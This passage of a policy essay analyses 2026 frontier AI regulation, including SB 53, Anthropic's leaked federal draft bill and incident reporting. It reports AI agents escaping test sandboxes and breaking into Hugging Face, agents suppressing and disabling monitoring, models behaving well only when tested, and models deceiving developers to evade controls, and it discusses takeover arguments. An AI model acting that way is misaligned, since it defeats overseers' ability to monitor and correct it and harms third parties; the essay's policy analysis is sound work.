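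These two efforts can serve the same purpose. A company that dislikes having fifty sets of rules can push for states to adopt the same rules or for federal law to override them. Either would also make it less likely that one state adopts much stricter rules. OpenAI's proposal for federal law, published in the spring of 2026, also emphasized preempting state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a nonprofit's commentary, found that the proposal specified preemption far more fully than how to measure danger, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessing.

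Illinois passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, in 2026, and Anthropic supported it as a transparency measure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* grouped SB 315 with the California and New York laws when comparing them with the bipartisan draft in Congress.

Two California bills concern the people who would check AI developers. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and that certified developers get a defence against lawsuits over harm their models caused. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a state register of AI auditors and standards for their conduct. The original SB 813 shows why support for audits can mean little, since a developer might gladly pay for a certificate that removes the risk of a court judgment a thousand times as large.

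Companies have split more clearly over a proposal in the Massachusetts Senate that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risk. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI about it.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic's own proposals are the best-documented case of what a frontier developer wants when it writes the rules itself. Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework in June. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations, provided that their yearly revenue from AI exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. They would test for four dangers:

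- biological weapons;
- offensive hacking;
- loss of control;
- automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

They would publish a risk report every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue.

The framework said Congress should override state law only if it adopted a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. It offered several options for blocking dangerous models. In one, an agency could prohibit further releases if an independent evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe or had lacked the time or access to evaluate properly.

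On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A company spokesperson told Reuters that it put the framework's proposals into legislative form, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the draft, the government could block a model only in this way:

1. An independent evaluator, registered with the Commerce Department, reviews the developer and its models periodically. If it finds an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists, it tells the department within 72 hours of finishing.
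2. The Commerce Department decides whether to act. No other federal department, agency or officer may suspend a model.
3. The department asks a federal judge in the District of Columbia for an order.
4. It must show a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.
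5. The judge decides.

Most of the argument has been about the last two steps. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, noted that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

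Anthropic's leaked draft bill would override state laws on frontier developers' risk disclosures, outside evaluations and incident reports, which would remove most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It would also stop states from suspending a model to prevent a catastrophe. States would keep their laws on child safety and civil rights, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

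Calvin thought the draft bill would leave people less protected than they are now because it would preempt state law. A state court can already order a defendant to stop doing something dangerous. The bill would remove that power over frontier models and replace it with a federal power that is harder to use. It is uncertain whether a state court would order a halt to a frontier model, but the bill would prevent it from doing so.

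The draft also has weaker rules for evaluators than the framework, which had suggested licensing them, paying them from a common fund and assigning them to developers at random. The draft lets evaluators certify their own qualifications and lets the developer pay them, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the easiest audit at the lowest price.

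The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, includes licensed verifiers and an emergency halt power. Bullock considered Anthropic's draft weaker overall, but he called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. Anthropic's draft would give auditors better access to information and employ them continuously. Hashim, who otherwise thinks the draft is bad, also prefers its rules on company security and on models that escape containment.

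### Mowshowitz's criticism and Cimino's reply

The day after the leak, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz set out his main objections in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He argued that the draft was weaker than Anthropic's own framework, so by the framework's test it should not have overridden any state law. He wrote that it was also weaker than a compromise members of Congress had proposed in the summer, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He added that Anthropic seemed more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that the government would be unable to enforce them against everyone.

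Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that weekend. thezvi reproduced much of the reply with his own answers. Cimino said that the draft turned the June framework into bill text for a few congressional offices that had asked to see it, and that it did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He then responded to four criticisms.

On preemption, he said Anthropic would revise the text to give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down its models. He also said some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left both state and federal regulation unconstrained. Even if that is true, it is a reason to concede preemption at the end of a negotiation, but Anthropic put it in the opening offer.

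He said that a court should be able to block a model quickly in an emergency, as it can act quickly on a workplace danger, and that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse. He conceded that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz thought the workplace comparison undercut the draft, because under federal workplace law a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. He wanted the same sequence for AI, with the government stopping the model first and arguing in court afterwards, because some AI disasters could not be undone.

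Cimino said the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz replied that the break-in at Hugging Face would not have met them, although any reasonable person would want such an event reported. He is partly wrong, because by Cimino's account the draft separately requires a report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems. And the blocking power depends on the harm a model threatens, so an incident that did little damage could still be evidence of a large risk. But a judge who owed the department no deference might not find that evidence persuasive.

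Finally, Cimino said Anthropic had responded to the summer's incidents, because a court could halt a model's use inside the company as well as its release. Mowshowitz agreed that this was a big improvement. Cimino also promised further proposals on evaluators, on stopping developers from seeking out lenient ones, and on slowing the whole industry when the risks warrant it.

David Sacks warned that the draft's lower threshold for what counts as a frontier model could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), a Russian report. The June framework's computation threshold is a tenth of California's, but the framework covered only companies that also earned $500 million from AI or spent $1 billion on research, and very few start-ups do either.

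Unlike the other companies, Anthropic had a reason to fear the blocking power. CNA notes that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's sales are reportedly running at $65 billion a year, or about $1.25 billion a week. If the suspended models brought in a fifth of that, a three-week suspension would have cost about $750 million in sales. A company in that position would accept a lot of testing and paperwork in return for a judge's oversight of the president's power to block its models.

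That motive is selfish, but it doesn't make the concern wrong. An official who can stop any model without giving evidence could use the power to punish a company for its politics, and Bullock conceded that someone who takes safety seriously might limit the power for this reason. But the draft went well beyond guarding against such abuse. A judge can guard against it while still giving weight to an independent evaluator's findings, and the risk of abuse by the president doesn't explain why states should lose their powers too.

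### How companies influence the rules

Anthropic said congressional offices had asked for the text of its bill. Companies commonly shape policy this way because legislators need their expertise. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, an early study of regulatory capture in AI, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts and counted how many mentioned each way industry might influence policy.

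| Channel | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research, for example by funding it | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials and the public learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials' deference to prestigious companies and people | 7 |
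| Media capture | Influencing what journalists report | 7 |

The experts worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily. Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise inside government, independent funding for research and better access for civil society.

The counts show which channels the experts thought of, not how much each one changes policy. The group was also small, at seventeen people, and they may have mentioned lobbying often because it is easy to see. Still, the study suggests looking at more than whether a company supports the final bill. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, agenda-setting had already narrowed the options, because the veto of SB 1047 had removed release bans from consideration in California.

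Information management may be the most important channel for AI. Mowshowitz points out that under Anthropic's draft, the developer would choose its evaluator, who would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If the evaluator were lenient, the Commerce Department might never learn that it had a case to bring.

Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Election spending is much larger. Anthropic pledged $20 million to support candidates who favour AI safety, while a committee favouring lighter regulation planned to spend $125 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). A company's total spending reveals little about what it asks for, since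 Anthropic lobbied for safety standards and export controls as well as for its own interests.

### Positions that cost does not explain

OpenAI's opposition to SB 53 is the best example of a company fighting a cheap rule. The bill's duties resembled OpenAI's existing practice, and a violation could cost it at most $1 million. OpenAI was most likely worried that if California could regulate frontier models, it could later require audits or forbid releases, and other states could do the same. A company that cares about profit may therefore fight a cheap rule to prevent more expensive ones later.

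This explanation is consistent with the idea that companies follow their profits. But if companies fight cheap rules because of what might come later, their opposition doesn't show that a rule would do much good. The trade groups opposed both SB 53 and SB 1047, so anyone who judged the bills by that opposition would have thought them about equally strong.

Cases of companies backing costly rules are rarer and less clear. Musk supported SB 1047 even though it would have covered xAI and exposed it to fines proportional to its training costs. He had warned about the dangers of AI for a decade, so his support may have been sincere. But xAI was then behind OpenAI, which Musk was suing, and a law that slowed everyone might have helped it catch up.

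Anthropic's support for SB 1047 is weak evidence because it came with so many reservations. The Massachusetts proposal is better evidence, because it calls for assessments every four months, while Anthropic's own framework calls for reports every six. The assessments would not be very expensive, though. Even if each one cost $25 million, Scott Alexander's estimate for a big company's testing, three a year would cost about 0.1 per cent of $65 billion in revenue. Anthropic's competitors would pay a similar amount, and Anthropic already works with outside evaluators.

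Anthropic's opposition in 2025 to a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws is harder to explain by profit. The ban would have protected the company, at no cost, from every state rule that has since applied to it. Amodei called it "far too blunt" because states would lose the power to act while Congress had no plan of its own. Perhaps he expected Anthropic's reputation for safety to be worth more than the savings. Fudan University researchers think that by listing the state laws Anthropic helped to pass, Amodei's essay on policy presents the company to investors as having an early advantage in complying with regulation.

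People within the same company also disagree about regulation. More than 100 current and former employees of frontier developers signed a letter supporting SB 1047 while most of their employers were fighting it. Many of them stood to lose money if the bill reduced the value of their shares. Executives who need to keep such employees may support a rule they would otherwise oppose, and some executives share their employees' fears.

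Frontier developers have often accepted the compliance costs of publishing plans, reporting incidents and, in Anthropic's case, undergoing regular outside evaluation. They have resisted provisions that would let somebody else delay a model, which would cost them more. The release ban was removed from the RAISE Act and never appeared in SB 53, and in its own draft Anthropic qualified the power to block a model more heavily than any other provision.

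One large exception is that by the end of November, six weeks after the leak, Amodei was asking Congress for a halt power and a mandatory wait before new models could help build their successors. The delays would impose real costs on Anthropic, but the rules would also bind its rivals, which fits the race game. So far this is only a request, and the October draft shows how much of such a proposal can be lost when Anthropic turns it into a bill.

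## How much do these rules reduce the risk of catastrophe?

Nobody has measured how much any AI law reduces the risk of catastrophe. California's SB 53 only took effect in January 2026, and catastrophes are too rare to show whether a law has made them less frequent. But we can trace the steps by which each kind of rule is supposed to reduce risk, and look for the one most likely to fail.

How much the law requires companies to report matters most because the chances of noticing, reporting and acting on an incident multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company notices 90 per cent of its dangerous incidents, the law makes it report 10 per cent of those, and officials act usefully on half of the reports. The rule then does some good in 4.5 per cent of incidents. Noticing every incident would raise that figure only to 5 per cent, while requiring the company to report half of the incidents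 it notices would raise it to 22.5 per cent.

| Rule | How it could reduce risk | Step most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | The company promises precautions and keeps its promises because outsiders are watching | The company promises little |
| Incident reports | The company reports a failure, and officials and other companies learn from it | The law does not cover the failure |
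| Whistleblower protection | An employee reveals a danger, and somebody acts on it | The person who hears about it has no power to act |
| Capability testing | A test reveals a dangerous ability, and the company secures the model or holds it back | Nobody has to act on the result |
| Independent audit | An auditor finds a weakness, and the company fixes it | The auditor does not get to see the weakness |
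| Security standard | Thieves find it harder to steal the model, and the model finds it harder to get out | Attackers improve faster than the defences |
| Power to halt | An official learns of a danger and stops the model | The official learns of it too late |

Some people who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence also support the lighter of these rules. They expect the rules to do little directly to reduce the risk of extinction. They see more value in exposing dangers, because the public and politicians are more likely to respond to a frightening incident if they hear about it.

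### Promises a company writes for itself

Governor Newsom, who signed SB 53, said it "does a little, not enough". The law makes a large developer follow its published safety plan but lets the developer decide what the plan contains. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". As the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out, a company can promise almost nothing and later drop even that. If a company discovers a catastrophic risk in a model already on the market, the law does not require it to reduce that risk.

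Defenders reply that publishing a promise makes it enforceable. A company could once abandon its safety policy at will, but now the attorney general can fine it for breaking a promise still in its plan. Jacobs reports in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* that Anthropic's Jack Clark called this "real accountability". ARI agrees that the law binds companies to their own commitments, but points out that the state has no systematic way to check whether they keep them.

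An early test came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's plan called for safeguards against deception and sabotage by models at that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the plan required them only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for that ability. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

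The Midas Project could make a legal accusation only because OpenAI had to publish a plan and follow it, which supports the defenders. But OpenAI had written the ambiguous sentence itself, and it chose the reading that allowed the release. A law that punishes companies for breaking promises gives them a reason to make vaguer ones. Because fines are capped at $1 million per violation, a large developer has only a fairly weak reason either to make its promises vaguer or to keep them.

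A company's public promises can also be used against it under older laws. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and called the company's safety assurances deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The suit relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law. The state seeks $2,500 for each violation, any profits from the alleged misconduct and a court order to change OpenAI's practices, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company far more than SB 53's fines. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

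*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy while the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. Its title phrase comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the governor, which also warned that "transparency alone is insufficient", because tobacco companies had misled the public despite the available evidence. According to another California State Assembly analysis, the yearly audits that legislators cut from SB 53 would have put the California report's advice into practice. Without them, the law does little to verify what companies say.

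### What companies must report

The laws of California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as a bodily injury. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but only if two further conditions hold:

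- the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it;
- the incident demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't tell whether an incident meets these conditions without an investigation, which the report is meant to start. Even the report of a qualifying incident contains little more than a date and a short summary. The California State Senate's release had described the bill as covering "loss of model control", which most readers would take to include models that escape from a test and attack another company.

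SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from models that their own staff use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Cal OES, the governor's emergency office, also receives the incident reports. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of duty can backfire if the law sets no minimum for the assessments, because a company that assesses less has less to report.

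Whistleblowers can fill some of these gaps. They can reveal what managers knew and when, which is hard to learn from a company's own report. SB 53 protects employees who disclose a critical risk as well as those who disclose a violation. This protection costs a careful company almost nothing, so it is one of the best candidates for a cheap and useful rule. But people inside the industry are already giving warnings, and no official in Sacramento or Washington has a clear power to act on them. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development, according to Mission Local.

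### Tests and security

Unlike an incident report, a capability test can reveal a danger before the model hurts anyone. But testing alone doesn't make the model safer. SB 53 requires developers to publish the results of their risk assessments but doesn't say what they must do if the results are bad. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, so a model might behave well only while it is being tested. And a company that knows what the test is can train its model to pass.

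Testing can also be dangerous. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, for which OpenAI had switched off their safety filters to get an accurate result. A law that required more such tests without requiring secure places to run them could cause more incidents like this.

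A security standard would address that problem more directly than most rules, because the same precautions can help prevent models from being stolen and from escaping. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*, but does not specify how strong that protection must be. After the July attack, OpenAI asked California to require both stronger security and monitoring of models during training and testing. It said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

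This measure plausibly reduces risk by a fair amount and costs a lot, as the cost argument predicts, yet OpenAI, a leading company, asked for it. OpenAI had already begun to pay for such safeguards, so a law would have raised its costs less than those of a rival that had not. Even good security probably can't stop the best-funded spies from stealing a model's weights, and OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. A standard would stop less skilled attackers and give a company more time to notice the others.

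### What the incidents of 2026 revealed

Events in the past year have largely answered an old objection to incident reporting, that there might be no incidents to report before it was too late. According to a complaint by the state of California, OpenAI told the state's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports and not confirmed attacks, but there is still plenty to learn from them.

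Five of the publicly known cases show how long the news took to come out and who broke it.

| Incident | When it happened | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July; OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible |
| An OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics portal | June | OpenAI identified it in August and told Australia on 10 September |
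| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during badly configured tests | From April | Anthropic announced it on 30 July |
| Agents tried and failed to hack a Canadian government website | 28 May and 9 June | Transluce, a research lab, told Canada on 28 September |
| An Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department | May and August | Anthropic announced it in October |

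The fastest disclosure came from the victim, Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the attack by itself days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. The Australian government learned of the Medicare portal breach through an e-mail to a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. OpenAI had found that breach only while reviewing 50 petabytes of data after the July attack. Transluce could not firmly attribute the Canadian attempts to any company, although they resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The visa applications became public because Anthropic reported them, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

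Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, counted 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to public disclosure was 70 days, and fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. If some incidents are still secret, the typical delay is longer than 70 days, because the count includes only disclosed ones.

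A deputy director of Cal OES told legislators in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local found that the law had not covered the breaches at Anthropic and Meta either. Arnold and Llerena think the attack may have met some of the conditions for reportable deception but probably not the one about catastrophic risk. Cal OES replied that the legislature never intended SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable for an ordinary data breach, but an AI system that escapes its developer and breaks into another company is close to what the people who wrote the law were worried about.

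A wider definition would have helped Australia only a little. SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in August, so its report would have been due between mid-August and mid-September, around the time it told Australia. Most of the delay came before the discovery, so a duty to monitor models, like the one OpenAI asked for, would have shortened the delay more. SB 53 also requires companies to report to California, so the report would have helped Australia only if the state had passed it on.

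Most of what the public knows about AI incidents came from companies that chose to disclose them or from outsiders who discovered them. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report. In October a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, but federal agencies then published only voluntary guidance. OpenAI has promised to alert victims as soon as it is confident that an incident has occurred, but it has not committed to a deadline.

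Voluntary disclosure puts candid companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI published detailed reports on the July attack and let outsiders investigate, and a spokesman complained that California's lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major developer has found. Whatever the merits of the suit, other companies that saw this have less reason to volunteer their own failures. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were silent in July, but as KQED noted, this did not mean that they had nothing to disclose, and Meta later reported an incident of its own. Requiring every developer to report would remove much of this disadvantage and would cost far less than delaying a model.

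### What an audit or a halt could have changed

OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack, but only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. It had noticed irregular activity in May. The groups also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards or its response had worked, so readers can learn much more from their report about the agents than about the company. A law could give auditors the right to ask the questions that OpenAI ruled out, which is probably the largest improvement that compulsory audits would bring.

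State Senator Scott Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. The bill required yearly audits, and an auditor who visited in June could have asked about the irregular activity and checked whether the test environment was isolated. But the audit might have taken place in November, and an auditor who only compared the company's conduct with its plan might never have looked at the test environment. Nathan Calvin of Encode claims only that the state could have started work on mandatory audits. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

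A power to halt any model would have come too late to stop the attack itself, which lasted about two and a half days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier who found an imminent danger would have up to 72 hours just to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The power might have helped in May or June if an official had known what OpenAI knew and had taken it seriously. Its usefulness therefore depends heavily on audits, monitoring and reports, because a Secretary who hears about problems 70 days late will mostly be stopping models that have already done the damage.

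California had to obtain its information after the attack. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to an August release from the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General. California's attorney general then subpoenaed the company about its cybersecurity incidents (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). When he sued in mid-November, four months after the attack, his office said that OpenAI had still not answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

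### When regulation raises the risk

So far the light rules look weak, as people who distrust industry-friendly regulation expect. But that doesn't show that heavier rules work, and some critics argue that heavier rules could make a catastrophe more likely.

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* makes the case in four short stories, which the author offers as illustrations of patterns:

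- *Misdirected effort.* A manager orders a company's safety researcher to stop studying abilities of a new model that worry her and to work only on a minor flaw in face recognition, because an outdated regulation holds up the release until somebody fixes it.
- *Favouritism.* An agency approves huge training runs by defence contractors, who know how to fill in its forms, and turns down a harmless safety experiment.
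- *Flight abroad.* America shuts down its AI companies. Research moves to countries that care less about safety, and within one to four years the world faces the same danger from more developers.
- *Concentration.* A licensing law bans powerful models that anyone can download, and a few companies come to dominate the economy.

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) that governments' incentives make such results likely. Politicians gain little from preventing harm that lies far in the future or falls mostly on foreigners, but a lot from having powerful AI at their disposal, especially for the military. A government with control over AI might therefore speed up the most dangerous work and slow down useful products.

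Salib argues that many objections to AI safety bills would apply to any law. For example, every agency has limited resources, and any official can use discretion badly. He also points out that SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act let companies choose their own precautions, so their safety teams would not have to spend time on an outdated checklist.

A regulator that can't require any particular precaution can't impose a mistaken one, which answers the story about face recognition. But ARI's complaint about SB 53 then applies again, because the regulator also can't require the precautions that are needed. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act tried to solve this with a general duty to act reasonably, which a court could apply to whatever methods were best at the time. Companies fought that duty harder than they fought publication, partly because nobody could tell them in advance what they would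 have to do to meet it.

Tabarrok's point about incentives is stronger, and it applies most to the power to halt. But governments can interfere with AI without a safety law. The Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models in June 2026, when Congress had passed no frontier AI law. A law that gave officials this power could also limit it by requiring them to show evidence of danger.

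Whether a rule backfires by driving development abroad depends on how much of it moves. Suppose, again with invented figures, that American developers create a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and that a rule cuts this to 6 per cent. Developers elsewhere would create a 20 per cent risk if they did all the work, and the risk from each place is proportional to its share. If a fraction x of development moves abroad, the total risk is

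(1 − x) × 6% + x × 20%

This is less than the original 10 per cent as long as x is below 4/14, or about 29 per cent. A rule about reports or test environments would be very unlikely to drive that much work abroad. Shutting down every American developer but no foreign ones could easily do so, which is why most serious proposals for a halt are international.

### Nobody knows how to require control

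It is harder to write a rule that prevents loss of control than one that keeps a model from helping with biological weapons. For biological weapons, a legislature can require the model to refuse certain requests, and testers can check that it does. But nobody has a test that proves a very capable model will stay under control, because a model able to deceive its developer might also deceive the testers. The FRONTIER Act would have verifiers judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but they would have little evidence about the risk of losing control of it.

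The companies' own findings are not very reassuring. California's complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, and OpenAI's later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Anthropic found it "very difficult" to turn its model Mythos 5 away from an attack on real people's software during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, even after telling the model it was on the wrong path. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to do this.

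Some people conclude that only a halt would be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In outline:

1. AI far more capable than people could kill everyone if it escaped control.
2. Nobody knows how to keep such an AI under control, or how to check that a method works before relying on it.
3. After a failure, nobody would be left to improve the rule.
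4. Therefore no rule that allows anyone to build such an AI is good enough, and governments should stop its development everywhere.

If the first three steps are right, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act are both far too weak, and the difference between them matters mainly for what they might lead to. The third step is probably the weakest, because it assumes that the first serious failure will be the last. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped control but killed nobody, and OpenAI tightened its safeguards afterwards. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, developers and regulators can learn from many more failures of that size. Nothing that has happened so far can settle whether those lessons will carry over to more powerful systems, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect that they won't, because a method that works on a system people can overpower may fail on one they can't.

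A halt would avoid the need to know how to control superintelligence, but somebody would still have to detect secret training runs and persuade rival governments to comply. Wiener, who wants slower development, has not called for a full pause. He told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle", since anyone can already download capable models, many of them developed abroad. A halt on training more powerful models could still work, because the enormous data centres required are hard to hide. Deciding when to lift it would be harder, because campaigners usually want the ban to last until somebody proves that superintelligence is safe, and nobody yet knows what would count as proof.

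## When is a compromise better than a fight that may be lost?

Someone who thinks the rules that companies accept are too weak still has to choose between taking one and fighting for a stronger rule that may never pass. Suppose a compromise is sure to pass and would cut catastrophic risk by c. The stronger rule would cut it by s, but the fight for it succeeds only with probability p. A defeat leaves the risk higher by l, perhaps because the winning side goes on to weaken the rules that already exist. On average, fighting does more good when

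p × s − (1 − p) × l > c

or, rearranged, when

p > (c + l) / (s + l)

If the stronger rule is ten times as good as the compromise (c = 1, s = 10) and a defeat does no harm (l = 0), fighting is better when the chance of success is above 10 per cent. If a defeat does twice as much harm as the compromise does good (l = 2), the chance must be above 25 per cent. The table gives the chance required for other invented values.

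| | Defeat is harmless (l = 0) | Defeat makes things worse (l = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1, s = 10 | 10% | 25% |
| c = 0.1, s = 10 | 1% | 17.5% |
| c = 3, s = 10 | 30% | 42% |
| c = 1, s = 3 | 33% | 60% |

People who make the cost argument think c is close to zero, and some of them infer that a fight is worth having even if the chance of winning is small. In the second row, that is true only if defeat is harmless. When l = 2, the fight needs a 17.5 per cent chance of success to be the better choice, even though the compromise is almost worthless. People who make the compromise argument mostly dispute p and l. Salib's warning that a failed bill leads to worse law or none is a claim about l.

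The choice is usually less stark than in the formula. A campaigner who loses may still be able to go back and accept the compromise. If there is an even chance of this, and defeat does no other harm, the fight in the first row needs only a 5 per cent chance of success. The figure is also 5 per cent if a loser cannot go back but the compromise has only an even chance of passing.

### The deal that Ball and Leicht proposed

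In October 2025 Dean Ball, who had recently left the Trump administration, proposed a compromise in his newsletter, in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. He also drafted the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. It had three main parts:

1. Frontier developers, which the bill would identify by their spending on AI research, publish how they test for and reduce serious risks.
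2. Developers of widely used language models publish a model specification, a document that sets out how they intend the model to behave, and explain what they change for children.
3. For three years, states may not pass laws that target AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health.

Ordinary liability law would continue to apply. Ball thought companies would give up very little in exchange for three years of preemption, since most frontier developers already wrote such safety documents. That implies a small c, because a duty to keep doing the same thing changes little. He also conceded that preemption works best where people agree on the right rules, and that on AI they didn't. He wanted the three years partly as time to find some agreement.

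A week later Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, endorsed the idea in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* but asked for more. He expected safety advocates to refuse a deal that mostly copied California's SB 53 into federal law, because it would risk their alliances with child-safety groups and labour unions for very little. He suggested adding light testing before release, or a few duties on the company as a whole. In return, federal law would preempt state laws on more subjects than its own safety rules covered.

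Leicht thought both sides should settle quickly, because he expected each of them to have less influence later. His case rested on three predictions.

- *Public attention would not help.* As voters noticed AI, they would worry about jobs and children, and politicians would write laws about those. Groups that could unite against a ban on state laws would not unite behind a rule against catastrophe. Leicht doubted that even warning shots, meaning alarming but limited incidents, would change this.
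- *Money would isolate safety advocates.* Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) with $100 million, could tell congressional offices which groups to avoid. Few voters cared about frontier safety, so the offices would have little reason to refuse. Other campaigners might then start to see safety groups as a liability.
- *Waiting for the midterms was a mistake.* Even if Democrats won, a partisan bill would probably not become law. The new Congress would not sit until January 2027, which is a long time in AI development, and by then the politics would be uglier.

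In terms of the formula, he was predicting that p was low and would fall.

### Preemption without a deal

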